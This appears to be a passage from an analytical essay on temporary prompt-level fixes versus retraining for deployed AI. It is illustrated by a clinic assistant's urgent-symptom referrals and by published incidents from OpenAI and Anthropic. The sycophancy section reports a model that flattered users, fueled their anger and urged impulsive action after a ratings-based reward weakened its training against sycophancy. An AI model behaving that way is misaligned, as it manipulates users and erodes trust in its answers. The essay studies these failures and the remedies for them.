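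Manufacturers can also get advance permission to retrain. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same contents. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalized principles for regulators who want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

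A plan helps only with changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new application. A plan by the clinic's supplier to retrain the assistant on recent booking conversations twice a year would probably not cover a rule about chest pain that the doctors wrote later. The rule might also give the assistant a new intended use, because software that only booked appointments would now sort patients by urgency. In that case the supplier would need to apply again whether it used a prompt, a filter or new weights.

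It is uncertain whether the FDA would regulate the clinic's assistant. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the agency had asked for comments on the subject in a discussion paper. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices. It does say that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device and cannot rely on an evaluation of the underlying model.

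Another question in the paper is how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates when another company supplies the model. If an operator uses a model through an online service, the supplier may be able to replace it, and a prompt that worked in testing may stop working even though the operator has changed nothing. The operator can reduce this risk by signing a contract that fixes the model version or by repeating the tests after each update.

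Adding a filter and leaving the weights unchanged still has practical benefits. The manufacturer can remove the filter to restore exactly the system that the regulator reviewed. Old test results for the model also remain valid, so new tests can focus on what the filter changes.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company watched early use for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

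OpenAI attributes the problem mainly to training. It had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The old system prompt may also have contributed. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had then found an "antidote." A leaked copy of that message included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone.

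If the new prompt counteracted the sycophancy, the updated model could give balanced answers when prompted differently. That is plausible, but OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic answers under the old prompt, under the new one or after the rollback. Its launch process did not test for sycophancy at the time. The rollback began within about a day, which left little time to find out whether the prompt would have been enough. The balanced answers users got after the rollback came from different weights, so they don't show how often the updated model could give them. There is also no evidence that OpenAI abandoned the prompt because balanced answers were too rare.

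Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's description of how its models should behave already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had trained a model that followed this old rule less well than its predecessor, and it could go back to the earlier model. After the rollback, it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when user ratings are good.

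### Goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives better data on a less serious incident, in which the company's models increasingly put goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. After GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. The reward used to train that personality had favored creature words, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

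If each response counts at most once, these shares limit how common the habit could have been in other responses. Even if every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin, only about 1.3 percent of the others could have done so. The model therefore already left goblins out nearly all the time in ordinary use.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the habit again. The company then added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This was a good use of a run-time fix because the training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and the prompt could suppress the habit until the next model.

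OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in Codex before and after the instruction was added. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so an outsider could run the same tasks with and without it and count the mentions. The command also lets any user turn the fix off. That is harmless here but would be unacceptable for a safety rule, which an operator has to keep where users can't edit it.

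The instruction also applied only to Codex. Gizmodo described chat logs from a user's GPT-5.5 agents outside Codex, at least one of which had written "goblin" several times in one day. A change to the weights would have reached every product that used the model, but a prompt has to be added to each product separately.

### A prompt that made coding worse

In a third incident, the runtime change itself reduced quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on April 16, 2026, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. The line limited text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt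 to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic deleted the line on April 20.

Two other changes made the problem harder to diagnose. Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort on March 4, and on March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. The company could reverse each change quickly once it found the cause, but the three changes affected users for 34, 15 and 4 days.

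Opus 4.7 could write short answers, but it was difficult to get them without making its code worse, and counting words would not have revealed that problem. Anthropic also used training and product changes to reduce length, and it does not report how much the prompt contributed. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### What such accounts leave out

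None of the three accounts gives p, the probability of the wanted behavior before the fix. The goblin figures allow a rough bound on p for ordinary ChatGPT responses, but not for the model and product that received the instruction. Without p, a reader can't tell whether a prompt made a rare behavior common or only a common one slightly more reliable.

The companies also combined their remedies. To separate the effects of the prompt change and the rollback in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to run both models with both prompts on the same conversations and publish the rate of sycophancy for each of the four combinations. This comparison is easy for a developer that keeps old versions, but outsiders usually can't make it once the old model has been withdrawn.

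The published incidents are also a biased sample. Users could notice all three faults in ordinary use, and both companies chose to write about them. A developer has little reason to write about a problem that a prompt quietly solved, and a patient may never find out that an assistant failed to forward a message. The proportion of published incidents in which a prompt worked is therefore a poor estimate of how often prompts work.

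The three fixes targeted flattery, mentions of goblins and lengthy writing. Like the safety experiments with language models, they involved getting a model to do less of something, so they are weak evidence about rules like the clinic's.

### When the fix is not enough

Suppose the clinic adds its rule about chest pain and similar symptoms to the system prompt, and tests show that the assistant now properly refers 60 percent of urgent messages. If 40 of the 2,000 weekly messages are urgent, 16 patients a week still don't reach a nurse.

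The clinic could use a classifier to flag messages that may be urgent and send them to its staff. A classifier that catches 95 percent of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would send staff 136 messages a week. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take nearly seven hours, and two urgent messages would still go undetected. Staff would have to keep doing this work for as long as the arrangement lasted, and someone would have to be on duty when the messages arrived. A separate program could forward the flagged messages automatically, which would save staff time but leave the same two undetected.

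Narrowing the permitted uses takes less work, but it can hide a danger without removing it. If patients can only pick a time from a list, the assistant no longer has to interpret symptoms, but a patient with chest pain may book an appointment for later in the week. The clinic would at least have to tell patients on the same screen when to call an ambulance. Narrowing works better when the excluded use causes the problem. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which accounted for one response in forty but was the source of most of the mentions of goblins.

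Retraining can make the referral itself reliable, but it takes time and needs examples, new tests and perhaps a new approval. If retraining takes six weeks, the clinic will miss about 96 urgent messages during that time with the prompt alone, or about 12 if it also sends flagged messages to staff. Retraining can also introduce new faults, as OpenAI's sycophancy update did.

Withdrawing the model protects patients from its mistakes but also removes everything useful it does. At three minutes per message, the clinic's staff would need 100 hours a week to answer all 2,000. OpenAI had a better option because it could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which was less sycophantic. Restoring an older version usually doesn't help with a new rule, since the older versions don't follow it either. Withdrawal is still the right choice when a failure could be severe and nobody else would catch it.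 Even a prepared company took a day to change models, so an operator should plan in advance how to switch the system off.

A temporary run-time fix is reasonable when it clearly improves on the current behavior, someone can catch the remaining failures, and a lasting remedy is coming. The clinic's prompt meets the first condition even at 60 percent, so the clinic can use it without waiting for retraining. But it should keep passing flagged messages to staff even with the prompt in place.

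How long a fix can stay in place depends on how many failures will accumulate. If the clinic improves its system until it misses only 1 percent of urgent messages, it will still miss one about every two and a half weeks. That may be acceptable for six weeks if a nurse reads through each day's messages in the evening. Without the nurse, the clinic would miss urgent messages from about 42 patients in two years. The clinic should therefore set a date for replacing the fix, and a number of failures at which it would replace the fix sooner.

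An instruction that fixes one model can also cause problems in its replacement. Anthropic has told its developers to use each model-specific instruction only with the model it was written for. When the retrained assistant arrives, the clinic should test it with and without the old instruction and delete the instruction if it no longer helps.
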